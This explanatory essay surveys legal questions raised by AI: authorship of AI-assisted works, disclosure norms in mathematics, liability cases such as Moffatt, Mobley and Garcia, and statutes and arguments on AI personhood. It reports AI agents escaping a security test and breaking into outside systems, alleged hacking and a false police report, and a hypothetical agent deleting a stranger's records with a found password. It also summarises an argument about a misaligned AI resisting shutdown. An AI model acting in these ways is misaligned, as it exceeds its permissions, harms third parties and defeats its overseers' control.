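In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court reached nearly the opposite result from the Copyright Office. A man named Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a portrait of a young woman, and a blogger named Liu had put it beside a poem without his permission. The court held that the picture was a copyrightable work and that Li was its author. It relied on his choice of model, his prompts and their order, his settings, and his repeated adjustments until he had the picture he wanted. It also reasoned, as Allen does, that people do less of the work as cameras improve and that copyright still covers their photographs. Liu had to apologise and pay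 500 yuan, about $70.

The judges agreed with Millett that the machine could not be an author, but disagreed with the Copyright Office about how much of a picture a human has to decide. Li had labelled the picture as an AI illustration when he posted it. The judges thought people should disclose this, and they did not hold his disclosure against him.

Later Chinese rulings have been more demanding. In 2025 a court in Changshu, near Shanghai, protected a picture of a half-heart balloon that its maker had generated with Midjourney and then revised. A court in nearby Zhangjiagang refused to protect pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs, because the designer's prompts were simple and she could not reproduce or document how she had made them. The same year the Beijing Internet Court itself rejected the claim of a man who had no original record of how he made a picture of a cat pendant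 and offered a reconstruction instead. People who claim copyright in an AI-assisted picture in China now risk losing if they have not kept their prompts and drafts.

In December 2021 the Canadian Intellectual Property Office registered Ankit Sahni, an Indian intellectual property lawyer, and an AI painting tool called RAGHAV as co-authors of the picture *Suryast*. Sahni had taken a photograph of a sunset and used RAGHAV to redo it in the style of van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. In July 2024 a legal clinic at the University of Ottawa asked the Federal Court to cancel the registration or, failing that, to remove RAGHAV and leave Sahni as sole author. The clinic argued that an author must be human under Canadian copyright law.

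The registration proves little about Canadian law, since the office records applicants' claims without checking whether the work qualifies. But courts treat an entry on the register as evidence of copyright, so an unexamined claim can put anyone Sahni sues at a disadvantage. Listing RAGHAV as a co-author also makes the term of protection impossible to calculate, because copyright in a joint work lasts until 70 years after the last author dies. The US Copyright Office did examine *Suryast*, and refused to register it in December 2023. It decided that Sahni had supplied a photograph, a style and a number setting the strength of the style, and that RAGHAV had determined what the picture looked like.

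### The advantage of saying less

Sahni, Allen and Kashtanova would have had an easier time with American officials if nobody had known they used AI. Since March 2023, the Copyright Office has required applicants to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial and to give up their claim to it. An applicant who discloses the AI's part therefore gets a narrower copyright than one who hides it, even if their pictures are the same. Neither Kashtanova's first application nor Allen's mentioned Midjourney. The Office caught Allen's omission only because the prize had made his picture famous.

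Patent examiners know little about what an AI system contributed to an invention, because the USPTO does not ask applicants. It presumes that the people an application names are the true inventors, and it tells examiners to reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, advises companies to document the human contribution and to avoid naming AI systems in application materials. This advice is sound and following it is not dishonest, but the records a company assembles to prove that humans conceived an invention will naturally focus on what the humans did.

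The rules also affect applicants who have already named an AI system as an inventor in another country. An inventor who files abroad first can usually keep that earlier date when applying in the United States, which matters if a rival files in between. The USPTO will not honour the date if the foreign application names only an AI system as the inventor. If it names both a person and a machine, the applicant must leave the machine off the American form.

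Lying on a copyright registration form is an offence, and a copyright owner who knowingly gives false information can lose the registration. In 2022 the Supreme Court held that an honest mistake about the law is an excuse, which makes it harder to prove that an owner knew the information was false. Someone who sincerely believes that 600 prompts made her the author might well be excused.

The main check is a lawsuit. A company accused of copying the chemist's coating can demand her chat history and question her under oath about where the formula came from. If she had left out a human colleague, she could usually save the patent by adding the colleague's name. If the model conceived the coating, there is no human name to add and the patent fails. Accused infringers have good reason to look for this, but most patents and copyrights never reach a court, and there is no uncredited person to complain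 as there would be in an ordinary dispute over credit.

### Credit for a theorem

Mathematics is a useful comparison because credit there has almost no legal force. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the theorem, and nobody can patent a theorem. Authors gain reputation from a paper and take the blame for its mistakes. Mathematicians and AI companies can therefore settle authorship however they like, but they have not agreed on how.

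OpenAI signs its papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author, *Quanta Magazine* reported in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026). The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published in June 2026 and endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, lists among the values of mathematics that each result has identifiable authors, who get the credit for it and answer for its mistakes. More than 4,000 people have signed the declaration, according to its *Signatories* page. It asks mathematicians to disclose every AI tool they use and not to name AI systems as authors, The Next Web reports.

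Anthropic's practice tells readers where the work came from and keeps humans from taking credit for it, as Abbott said naming DABUS would. But it leaves unclear who will respond when a reader points out an error. OpenAI's signature makes that clearer, and it resembles the American rule that treats an employer as the author of its staff's work. That resemblance would not help OpenAI claim copyright, because Millett held that a human must have created the work in the first place.

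Physicists have tried a compromise. *What does generative AI mean for science?* (Middleton, Shaw and Gauntlett) describes a February 2026 paper by four theorists that also lists Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, "on behalf of" ChatGPT 5.2. Listing Weil in the machine's place provides a person who can be questioned, but it makes him answerable for work he may not have done.

Many mathematicians don't mention AI in their papers, even though they face no legal penalty for disclosing its use. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, read all the new preprints in two fields during one week of September 2026. Of the 152 preprints, 85 had no statement about AI, 53 disclosed using it for the mathematics itself, 8 disclosed using it only for things like language and figures, and 6 stated that it had not been used. The missing statements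 don't prove concealment, since some of the 85 probably involved no AI and their authors saw no reason to mention it. When De Bie wrote to the authors, 33 replied and several promised to add a statement, which suggests that some had forgotten or that there is no custom of including one. But some refused to name the model they had used.

De Bie wants authors to name the model and the theorem or lemma it worked on. Guo (2026), in *Evaluating mathematical merit*, wants them to describe what the tools did without advertising a product. William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that journals and conferences should require detailed statements. The publisher Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will make AI statements compulsory for new submissions by the end of the year. Editors, like patent examiners,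 will have little ability to check such statements.

Guo, who teaches at Renmin University in Beijing, also proposes a stricter way to assign credit. Evaluators would subtract everything that standard AI tools could have reproduced, even if a human did it by hand, and credit what is left, such as choosing the problem, finding the decisive reformulation or taking responsibility for the result. Authors would then have little reason to hide a machine's help, because they would gain no credit by hiding it. The rule would be harsh, though, on a student who spends a month proving a lemma that a model could prove in a minute. The Copyright Office would still protect the student's written proof, because protection depends on who made the work, not on whether a machine could have made it.

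## If an AI system is not a legal person, who answers for the harm it does?

The people and companies behind an AI system answer for the harm it does, but only if a victim can prove fault, a defect or another ground that the law already recognises. The rulings against animals and machines do not provide that ground. Similarly, a lawnmower is not a legal person, but that does not settle whether an injured gardener should sue the neighbour who lent it or the company that made it.

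### Two meanings of "agent"

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, part of a November 2026 lawsuit against the leading AI companies, uses "agent" in the software industry's sense, for a system that can "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". In the much older legal sense, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. A sales manager who signs a contract within her authority binds her company. An employer must also generally pay for the harm an employee carelessly causes on the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this vicarious liability.

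Both parties to an agency relationship have to be persons. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise American law for judges, concluded in 2006 that a computer program cannot legally be an agent. It called programs "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". Judge Millett similarly read the Copyright Act as treating machines as tools. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted since 1999, two programs can still form a contract for their users even if no human read the terms.

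Treating software as a tool can leave a victim worse off than treating it as an employee. If a clerk carelessly deletes a stranger's records, the stranger can collect from the clerk's employer without showing that the employer was careless. If a program deletes them, there is no careless employee, so the stranger has to show that the company itself did something wrong, such as giving the program too much access.

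### An airline, a hiring tool and a companion chatbot

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot suggested that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction afterwards. Airline staff later told him that Air Canada did not allow this, according to *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a decision of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, an online body that decides small claims in British Columbia.

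Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". That wording is his, so it goes too far to say that the airline claimed legal personhood for its chatbot. Rivers answered that the chatbot is "still just a part" of the airline's website. Low (2024) highlighted the same passage in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*.

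Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which the Canadian law firm Lerners breaks into five steps: the airline owed him a duty of care, its statement through the chatbot was untrue, it made that statement negligently, he relied on it, and he lost money as a result. Rivers decided that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, but he had almost no evidence of how the airline had built or tested it. A better-prepared company might have made him examine that step more closely. Air Canada had to pay Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars plus interest and fees, and said it would comply. Business Law Today notes that the tribunal is not a court. Judges do not have to follow the decision, although lawyers often cite it.

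The second case is against Workday, which sells software to employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man in his forties with a disability, says he applied for more than a hundred jobs through Workday's systems and was rejected by nearly every employer. He sued Workday in federal court in California in 2023, alleging that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability. Employment law mostly regulates employers, and Workday was not hiring for these jobs. Mobley therefore argued that Workday was an employment agency, an indirect employer, or an agent of the employers, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). The judge dismissed his first complaint but let him try again.

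In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted the agent theory. The federal discrimination laws define an "employer" to include its agents, and she found it plausible that Workday's customers had handed the company their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* observes that she relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. On her reasoning, a company that sells a spreadsheet would not become an employer's agent just because the employer used the spreadsheet to sort applicants by its own criteria.

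The agent in the Mobley ruling is Workday, a corporation, not its software. The software's independence mattered because it showed how much of the decision the employers had delegated to Workday. Air Canada pointed to its chatbot to avoid liability, but under the Mobley ruling, the more a program decides, the easier it is to sue the company that sells it.

No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's software discriminates, which Workday denies. In May 2025, Lin let Mobley and four others notify other applicants aged 40 and over that they could join the age claim. The group may include millions of people, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025). After both sides exchange evidence, Workday can still argue that the applicants' situations are too different for one case (Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim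 Class Action*).

Workday then argued that the federal age law protects employees, not job applicants. Lin disagreed in March 2026, but she dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, with permission to amend them (HR Dive). In June she let applicants in other states proceed with California claims because the screening allegedly took place at Workday's California headquarters (People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026)). On 6 July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately to the Ninth Circuit, so the case continues before her (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

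In the third case, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking with chatbots on Character.AI, the company's service that lets users talk to invented characters. The defendants argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the chatbots' words. They based this on users' right to receive speech, whatever its source, and did not claim that a chatbot has a right to speak.

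In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She accepted that the company could raise its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" at that stage. She also treated the app as a product, so Garcia could bring product liability claims over defects in the app, but not over the ideas or expressions in it. A missing age check clearly counts as a defect in the app. A chatbot's habit of declaring love for a child is much harder to classify, because the company designed the system that produces the habit, but the harm comes through words.

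Conway also kept Google in the case, partly on the theory that it had supplied a component of the product. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed in principle to settle, although the Tech Justice Law Project, a legal organisation that tracks such cases, still listed Garcia's as active in February. A settlement would prevent any appeals court from reviewing Conway's ruling. The ruling does not bind other judges, but it came early enough to influence other families' lawyers. The project's *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup* (2025) counts seven new product liability suits against OpenAI over psychological harm that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT.

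### What a victim has to prove

Negligence is the most general claim. The victim must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable person or company, and so caused the harm. The second point is hard to prove when an AI system behaves unexpectedly. If a company tested a program sensibly and nobody could have foreseen what the program did, the company may not have been negligent, even though the victim is blameless.

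Product liability focuses on the product a company sold rather than on the company's conduct. A product can be defective because one unit was made incorrectly, because its design is unreasonably dangerous, or because it lacked a proper warning. Someone harmed by a bad design usually has to show that a safer design was available. Some judges doubt that software counts as a product, which is why Conway's ruling attracted so much attention.

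Some claims require proof of intent or knowledge, and an AI system's lack of a legal mind can help its maker defend against them. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a pending case in Illinois. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with an insurer in January 2024. A year later, the insurer alleges, she showed ChatGPT her correspondence with her lawyer and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT said he had, and she dismissed her lawyers and used it to write more than sixty court filings, at least one of which cited a nonexistent case. The insurer sued OpenAI for interfering with the settlement, helping her abuse the legal process, and practising law without a licence.

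OpenAI replied that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent" to interfere with anything. The insurer answered that it was suing OpenAI, that OpenAI was responsible for its tool, and that the company had shown the necessary intent through how it trained the model. The insurer also cited OpenAI's account of a July 2026 hacking incident, in which OpenAI described its AI agents as "hyperfocused" on a goal.

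Kalish thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by praising ChatGPT's help with legal work and then describing it as a predictor of words. The two positions seem partly compatible, since a program can draft a good motion without wanting anyone to break a settlement. But even if a court found that ChatGPT had intentions, that would not clearly help the insurer. The law treats a company as knowing what its employees learn on the job, and ChatGPT is not an employee, so the insurer needs evidence about people at OpenAI. Its allegation that OpenAI knew of the chats through its monitoring of users is more promising than its argument about training, because training a model to be agreeable is very different from intending to disturb one insurer's settlement.

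If the same words had come from an unlicensed friend, Kalish writes, the claim about practising law would be open and shut.

### Elephants, dogs and ships

Animals are an old example of something that acts for itself and can cause harm but cannot be sued. New York's judges said that Happy the elephant could not bear legal duties, but anyone she injured could have sued the zoo. In 1890 the English Court of Appeal held the exhibitors of an elephant liable for its attack on a man, even though the jury found that they had not known it was dangerous. Under the traditional rule, which most American states still follow, the keeper of a wild animal is liable for harm caused by its dangerous nature, even if the keeper was careful.

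The keeper of a dog or horse has traditionally been liable without negligence only if he knew, or had reason to know, that the particular animal was unusually dangerous. Many states, including California, now make dog owners pay for bites regardless of what they knew. No one is liable when a wild deer runs into a car, because no one keeps the deer. Neither the dog nor the deer is a legal person, so the difference comes entirely from the rules about keepers.

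No court has placed AI systems in either group. The rule for dogs is probably the closer fit, because developers test their models and publish what they find. A company that has reported its own model breaking out of restricted environments would find it hard to claim that the next escape was unexpected. But a dog has one keeper at a time, while an AI agent may have a developer who trained it, a business that sells access to it and a customer who instructs it, each controlling a different part of its behaviour.

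Ships come closer to being liable for the harm they do. Judge Fletcher mentioned them in the whales' case as things that can sue, but in admiralty law they are more often defendants. If a ship damages a pier, the pier's owner can sue the ship by name, a federal marshal can seize it, and the court can sell it to pay the claim. In *The China*, a US Supreme Court case of the 1860s, a steamship sank another vessel while a pilot was in charge. The justices held the ship liable even though state law had forced the pilot on its owners.

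Seizing a ship works because it is valuable, is in one place at a time and often belongs to someone in another country who is hard to sue. Most AI agents have none of these features. Seizing one copy of an agent would leave the others running and give the victim nothing to sell. The useful part of the idea is seizing property, which does not require treating the software as a person. American prosecutors already bring cases against cryptocurrency itself to confiscate it, and could do the same with money that an AI agent held in a digital wallet.

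### Who can sue before the worst happens?

Someone whose files an AI agent has destroyed can easily show an injury, but people who want a court to prevent a future disaster have a harder time. Article III requires them to show that the harm is "certainly impending", or at least that there is a substantial risk of it, before a federal court can hear their case. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists argued that the money they had spent on travel and other precautions against feared government surveillance was an injury. The US Supreme Court held that they could not create an injury by spending money to avoid a harm they merely feared.

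The fact that a danger threatens everyone does not by itself bar a lawsuit over it. The difficulties are showing how likely the danger is, connecting it to a particular company, and persuading a judge that an order against that company would help if its competitors carried on. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about whether anyone could bring such a case.

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a California state court, where Article III does not apply. The groups were the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the consumer organisation Public Citizen, the child-safety group Heat Initiative, and the Alliance for Secure AI. They alleged that AI agents from some of the companies had acted without human direction to enter, or try to enter, outside computer systems without permission and, in one case, to send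 the police a false report. They also quoted the companies' executives on the danger of AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about one in four.

According to Hetzscholdt's *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged the most serious incident, in which its agents broke out of a security test in July 2026 and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The nonprofits' other claims remain allegations. None of the defendants had filed a response in court by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). Meta declined to comment, and the others did not immediately reply to reporters (Claims Journal, *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*,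 2026).

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They list five practices that they consider unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence
- deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control

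They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance, meaning an interference with the public's health or property. They want an order that stops each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day they sued, and that stops AI systems from directing research into stronger ones (EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026)).

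Until 2004, anyone could sue under this law on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused it by sending small businesses demands for money over trivial violations, and California's voters changed it. A private plaintiff must now have "lost money or property" because of the practice. As far as their public statements show, none of the groups was hacked. They instead claim to have diverted resources from other planned work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

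This argument is stronger in California than it would be in a federal court. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna because the association's staff had spent at least 200 hours responding to one of Aetna's policies. The court held that staff time counts as lost money or property if it was spent responding to a threat to the organisation's mission, not preparing the lawsuit. A year later, the US Supreme Court ruled that doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug could not sue, and wrote that an organisation cannot "spend its way into standing" by campaigning against what it opposes.

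The Irreplaceable Education Fund may have a stronger claim to standing than the Alliance for Secure AI. An education charity that drops other projects to work on AI risk has plausibly diverted resources, whereas an organisation founded to work on AI was arguably doing its ordinary job. A case can normally proceed if one plaintiff has standing. The injury that would bring this case before a judge is therefore some hours of staff time, although the groups say the danger includes human extinction.

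Even if the groups have standing, they must prove their case and justify the order they want. Hetzscholdt finds their evidence of real control problems persuasive but the case for this injunction much harder. He notes that nobody can predict aircraft or medicines perfectly either, yet regulators still manage the risks. That is a fair objection to the argument from incomplete understanding, but it holds only if someone has tested the controls and can enforce them, which is largely what the groups dispute. California judges may also refuse an order under this law if it would make them settle complicated policy questions that belong to legislators or regulators, as a freeze on a whole industry's research easily could.

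State governments can sue without showing that they lost anything. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The judge had not decided Florida's request by mid-November. The eight states that sued in October want penalties, and they want self-improving models banned unless OpenAI can ensure that the models share human values. In another case, subscribers have accused four AI companies of illegally agreeing to slow down.

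### An agent deletes a stranger's records

A property manager in San Diego asks an AI agent to remove duplicate files from her company's online storage and tells it to touch nothing else. She subscribes to the agent through a small software firm, the deployer, which built it on a large AI developer's model. The agent finds a plumbing contractor's password in a shared spreadsheet and uses it to open his storage, where it mistakes his customer records for duplicates and deletes them. He pays $40,000 to rebuild them. He has no contract with the manager, the firm or the developer.

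The contractor will probably think of suing the property manager first, since it was her agent in the everyday sense. The federal hacking law requires intentional access, and the old property claim for interfering with someone's belongings has a similar requirement, but she did not mean to open his storage. Arguing that the agent was her instrument and its acts were hers would not help him much, because she still would not have intended the access. He would have to prove that she was careless. Her narrow instruction counts in her favour, but she would be in trouble if the agent had asked to use the password and she had clicked "approve" without reading the request.

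He might also argue that the software firm was her legal agent, as Workday was for the employers. The firm could be an agent because it is a legal person. But Mobley could rely on a statute that covers employers' agents, while the contractor would face the general rule that a customer is not usually liable for the carelessness of an independent business she hires.

The software firm is the best target. It chose to let the agent use any password the agent found and delete files permanently without asking. A confirmation step or a 30-day recycle bin would have cost little, which is good evidence of both negligence and defective design. Garcia's case would help the contractor argue that an app can be a product, and he avoids the free-speech problem because his complaint is about deletions, not words. The firm could reply that software is not a product, or that lost data is a purely financial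 loss, which negligence and product liability law often does not compensate. Courts disagree about whether data is property. The firm's terms of service may limit what the property manager can recover from it, but the contractor never agreed to them.

The developer will say that it supplied a general model and that the firm decided what the agent could access. To answer this, the contractor needs to find out what the developer knew. If the developer's tests had shown the model using stray passwords, and it had neither fixed this nor warned the firm, he could reasonably claim that it was negligent or had sold a defective component. He can demand the test records once the lawsuit begins, though he may need an expert to read them and a lawyer willing to pursue a large company for $40,000. A jury may still put most of the blame on the firm if a simple confirmation step would have prevented the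 loss.

If the contractor named the agent as a fourth defendant, a court would dismiss the claim against it because it lacks the capacity to sue or be sued. Even if the judge kept the agent in the case, it has no assets or insurance, so a judgment against it would be worthless unless a legislature first gave such agents money of their own. Its logs would be valuable evidence, but the contractor can get them from the firm.

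Naming the agent could also cost the contractor money. In Arizona, for example, each defendant usually pays only for its own share of the fault, and a jury can assign shares to people who will never pay. If the law treated the agent as a person, the companies would have a strong incentive to blame it. If the jury put 60 percent of the fault on the agent, the contractor would collect $16,000 of his $40,000 from the companies and lose the rest.

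## What have legislatures and reformers done with the question courts left to them?

Judges who ruled against elephants and machines named as inventors often added that any change was a matter for legislators. The American state legislators who have acted have mostly declared that AI systems, and sometimes animals and rivers, are not legal persons. Scholars disagree about whether some legal status for AI would make people safer or help companies escape blame. They disagree partly because "personhood" can mean a right to sue, a right to own property, a duty to pay for harm or protection from harm. A legislature can assign one of these without the others.

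### Laws that rule personhood out

Idaho passed the first nonpersonhood statute in 2022. It forbids anyone in the state to grant personhood to AI, nonhuman animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". In *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (*Wake Forest Law Review*), Liebman (2026) examined the hearings to find out why the state passed it. The sponsor, Tammy Nichols, conceded that nobody in Idaho was seeking personhood for a nonhuman and called her bill "proactive". She said farm businesses feared personhood for livestock. Her first draft covered all "animals" and "inanimate objects", which arguably included humans and corporations, so she added the word "nonhuman" and an exception for companies and towns.

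Nichols warned her colleagues about three cases, and Liebman found that she was wrong about all of them. Nichols said that an oak in Georgia owns itself, but no judge has ever ruled on the tree. She said that an orangutan had kept her legal personhood when she moved from Argentina to Florida, but an Argentine appeals court had overturned the finding that the orangutan was a person. She also said that robots at a planned brothel in Houston were about to get workers' rights, but nobody there seems to have proposed this.

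Utah followed in 2024 with a law under which a governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI, inanimate objects, bodies of water, land, weather, plants or nonhuman animals, among other things. "Governmental entity" includes the courts and the legislature itself. The sponsor, Walt Brooks, said environmentalists were using personhood as a weapon, and he mentioned Happy the elephant and a river in Brazil. Campaigners in Utah also wanted legal personhood for the shrinking Great Salt Lake. Another legislator, Norm Thurston, said that giving animals the rights of a person would raise complicated questions about guardianship, which Judge Smith had also asked about the macaque.

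Republicans in the two states voted 162 to 5 for these laws, and Democrats voted 34 to 3 against them. Bills that cover only AI have attracted much wider support. Tennessee enacted one in April 2026 that excludes AI, algorithms, programs, computer hardware and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's statutes. According to FastDemocracy's *HB 849*, one chamber passed it by 93 to 2 and the other by 26 to 6. The law does not mention animals or rivers, so it would not affect a petition for an elephant. North Dakota's 2023 law is narrower than Idaho's because it defines "person" for interpreting other statutes and does not forbid anyone to grant personhood. The original North Dakota bill would also have denied personhood to corporations.

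Oklahoma's House passed a bill in March 2026 by 94 to 2 (The Regulatory Review, *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, 2026). Its sponsor, Cody Maynard, compared AI to a hammer and said that people were trying to marry AI companions (Straight Arrow News, *States rush to deny AI personhood*). Most of the state's AI bills stalled that session (Eger, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order for states*, 2026). In Ohio, a bill by the Republican Thad Claggett would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from legal personhood (Pluribus News, *States want to clarify*). It will probably lapse, since Trau expected the legislature to pass no AI regulation before its December deadline (*Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, 2026).

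In Kentucky, the Democrat Adrielle Camuel has proposed a law that would deny AI personhood and bar people from using it as a shield from criminal liability (James, September 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). The Idaho and Utah statutes also deny AI systems personhood, but they don't settle who is responsible for what the systems do.

A Missouri bill, *HB 1746*, goes beyond legal status. According to the Missouri House of Representatives' official summary, no AI system would count as conscious or self-aware under state law, or could be anyone's spouse. The Regulatory Review calls such laws premature, because research on AI consciousness is still developing, and objects that they close the question permanently. The first criticism is fair, since legislators can decide who may sue or marry but cannot settle by a vote whether a system has experiences.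 The second goes too far, because a later legislature can repeal any of these laws.

### Do the statutes fit any theory of personhood?

Liebman's main criticism is that the Idaho and Utah statutes conflict with both leading theories of legal personhood. The traditional theory counts any holder of legal rights or duties as a person, and Liebman treats protection from cruelty as a right. Both states require owners to feed and shelter many animals and forbid people to torture them. Utah also lets an animal be the beneficiary of a trust. If he is right, each state has made animals persons in some statutes while denying in another that they are persons. One Utah senator, Michael Kennedy, suggested that the legislature could give the Great Salt Lake a right to "be functional" without making it a person.

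The statutes fit no better with Visa Kurki's bundle theory, which draws no exact border between persons and nonpersons. If a ban on personhood forbids animals and AI systems to have anything in the bundle, it would conflict with the cruelty laws. If it forbids them only to have everything in the bundle, it would achieve very little, because young children do not have everything either. If it forbids them to have enough to count as persons, a judge would need to know how much is enough, and neither statute specifies the amount.

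This shows that the laws are confused, but it doesn't make them invalid. Legislators may define a word however they like, and Utah defined "legal personhood" as the legal rights and obligations of an individual or of any other person. The confusion will matter when a judge has to apply the laws. For example, a Utah judge might have to decide whether a law that let an AI agent hold a bank account would grant the agent personhood. Idaho's statute may be easier to read narrowly, because it is in the part of the state's code about who can be a party to a civil lawsuit.

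The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law in January 2025, arguing among other things that it violated the separation of powers. A trial judge dismissed the case that May, ruling that it was not a dispute a court could decide.

Liebman concludes that judges should stop sending questions about personhood to legislatures, because legislators handled them badly in these two states. His argument is stronger where the question belongs to the common law, as it did in Happy's case, than where a statute already defines who may sue. Two poor debates also do not show that legislators would do badly with a carefully drafted proposal.

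### The case for some legal status

The practical case for AI personhood begins with accidents that no human clearly caused. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", who would be "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed a letter against the idea, and later EU proposals left it out, according to *Tool or Colleague?*, an essay that argues against AI personhood.

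Lawrence Solum, an American law professor, asked in 1992 whether an AI could be a trustee, who manages property for someone else's benefit, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. One objection he considered to an AI trustee was that a program could not use good judgment when something unforeseen happened. He expected judges and juries to be sceptical, but thought they might change their minds if people dealt every day with systems that seemed to have complex intentions. Many people now deal with such systems every day, although seeming to have intentions is weaker evidence when a company has trained a system to talk like a person.

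Samir Chopra and Laurence White went further in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), arguing that the law could treat a program as its user's legal agent if that were the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. The user would then answer for the program much as an employer answers for an employee, which would help some victims who have no claim under present liability rules. The program would not need to own anything. Chopra and White also saw no legal obstacle to full personhood, since the law already grants it to ships and corporations, and they suspected that refusing it forever would be prejudice in favour of biological creatures.

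In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein base their case for AI rights on protecting people. They imagine a powerful AI system whose goals differ from those of the people around it. Under present law, its owners may switch it off or retrain it as soon as they notice, so it has a reason to resist first. People can foresee this, which gives them a reason to shut it down sooner. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would do better if both held back, but neither can trust the other to do so.

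Salib and Goldstein would give such a system the right to make contracts, own property and sue over wrongs done to it. It could then sell its work and keep the proceeds. Each bargain would be small, but a system that attacked its trading partners would lose all future bargains, and so would people who broke their promises to it. They think a bare right not to be switched off would do less, because it would give neither side anything to gain from cooperating.

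The argument holds only if trade remains worth more to the system than whatever it could seize. That may be true of an AI system that needs human suppliers and customers, but it becomes doubtful if the system can run factories and data centres by itself. The system must also believe that courts would enforce its contracts against humans. And its profits could pay for the resources it would need to resist people later. The proposal is therefore most promising for systems that are independent enough to have their own goals but still need people.

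### The case against

*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) makes the most detailed recent case against AI personhood. Erik Hoel is a neuroscientist, and Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with AI risk. They separate the natural personhood of humans from the "juristic" personhood of companies, and argue that natural personhood requires a conscious self that lasts over time, which current AI systems are unlikely to have. Even if a model were conscious, they say, its consciousness would be the wrong kind for personhood, partly because the model runs as many copies rather than as one continuing individual.

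Their objection to company-style personhood is that a few rights would lead to more. Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, points out that AI systems, unlike companies, can argue for their own rights. If they ever had the vote, their copies would soon outnumber human voters. Hoel and Aguirre are especially worried about Delaware, which is exploring a form of company run entirely by an AI agent. Companies have gained many constitutional rights, including the right to spend money on elections, and an AI that ran one could use them all.

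The history of corporations supports part of this argument. Corporations first had rights to own property and make contracts, and later won rights to free speech, but they have not won the right to vote or to habeas corpus. So courts and legislators can grant some rights without granting all of them, although the legislators who grant the first rights may not foresee where the process will stop. Hoel and Aguirre recommend that humans control every AI system, that owners register their systems, and that courts be able to read how a system reached its decisions. These rules could be useful whatever one thinks about consciousness.

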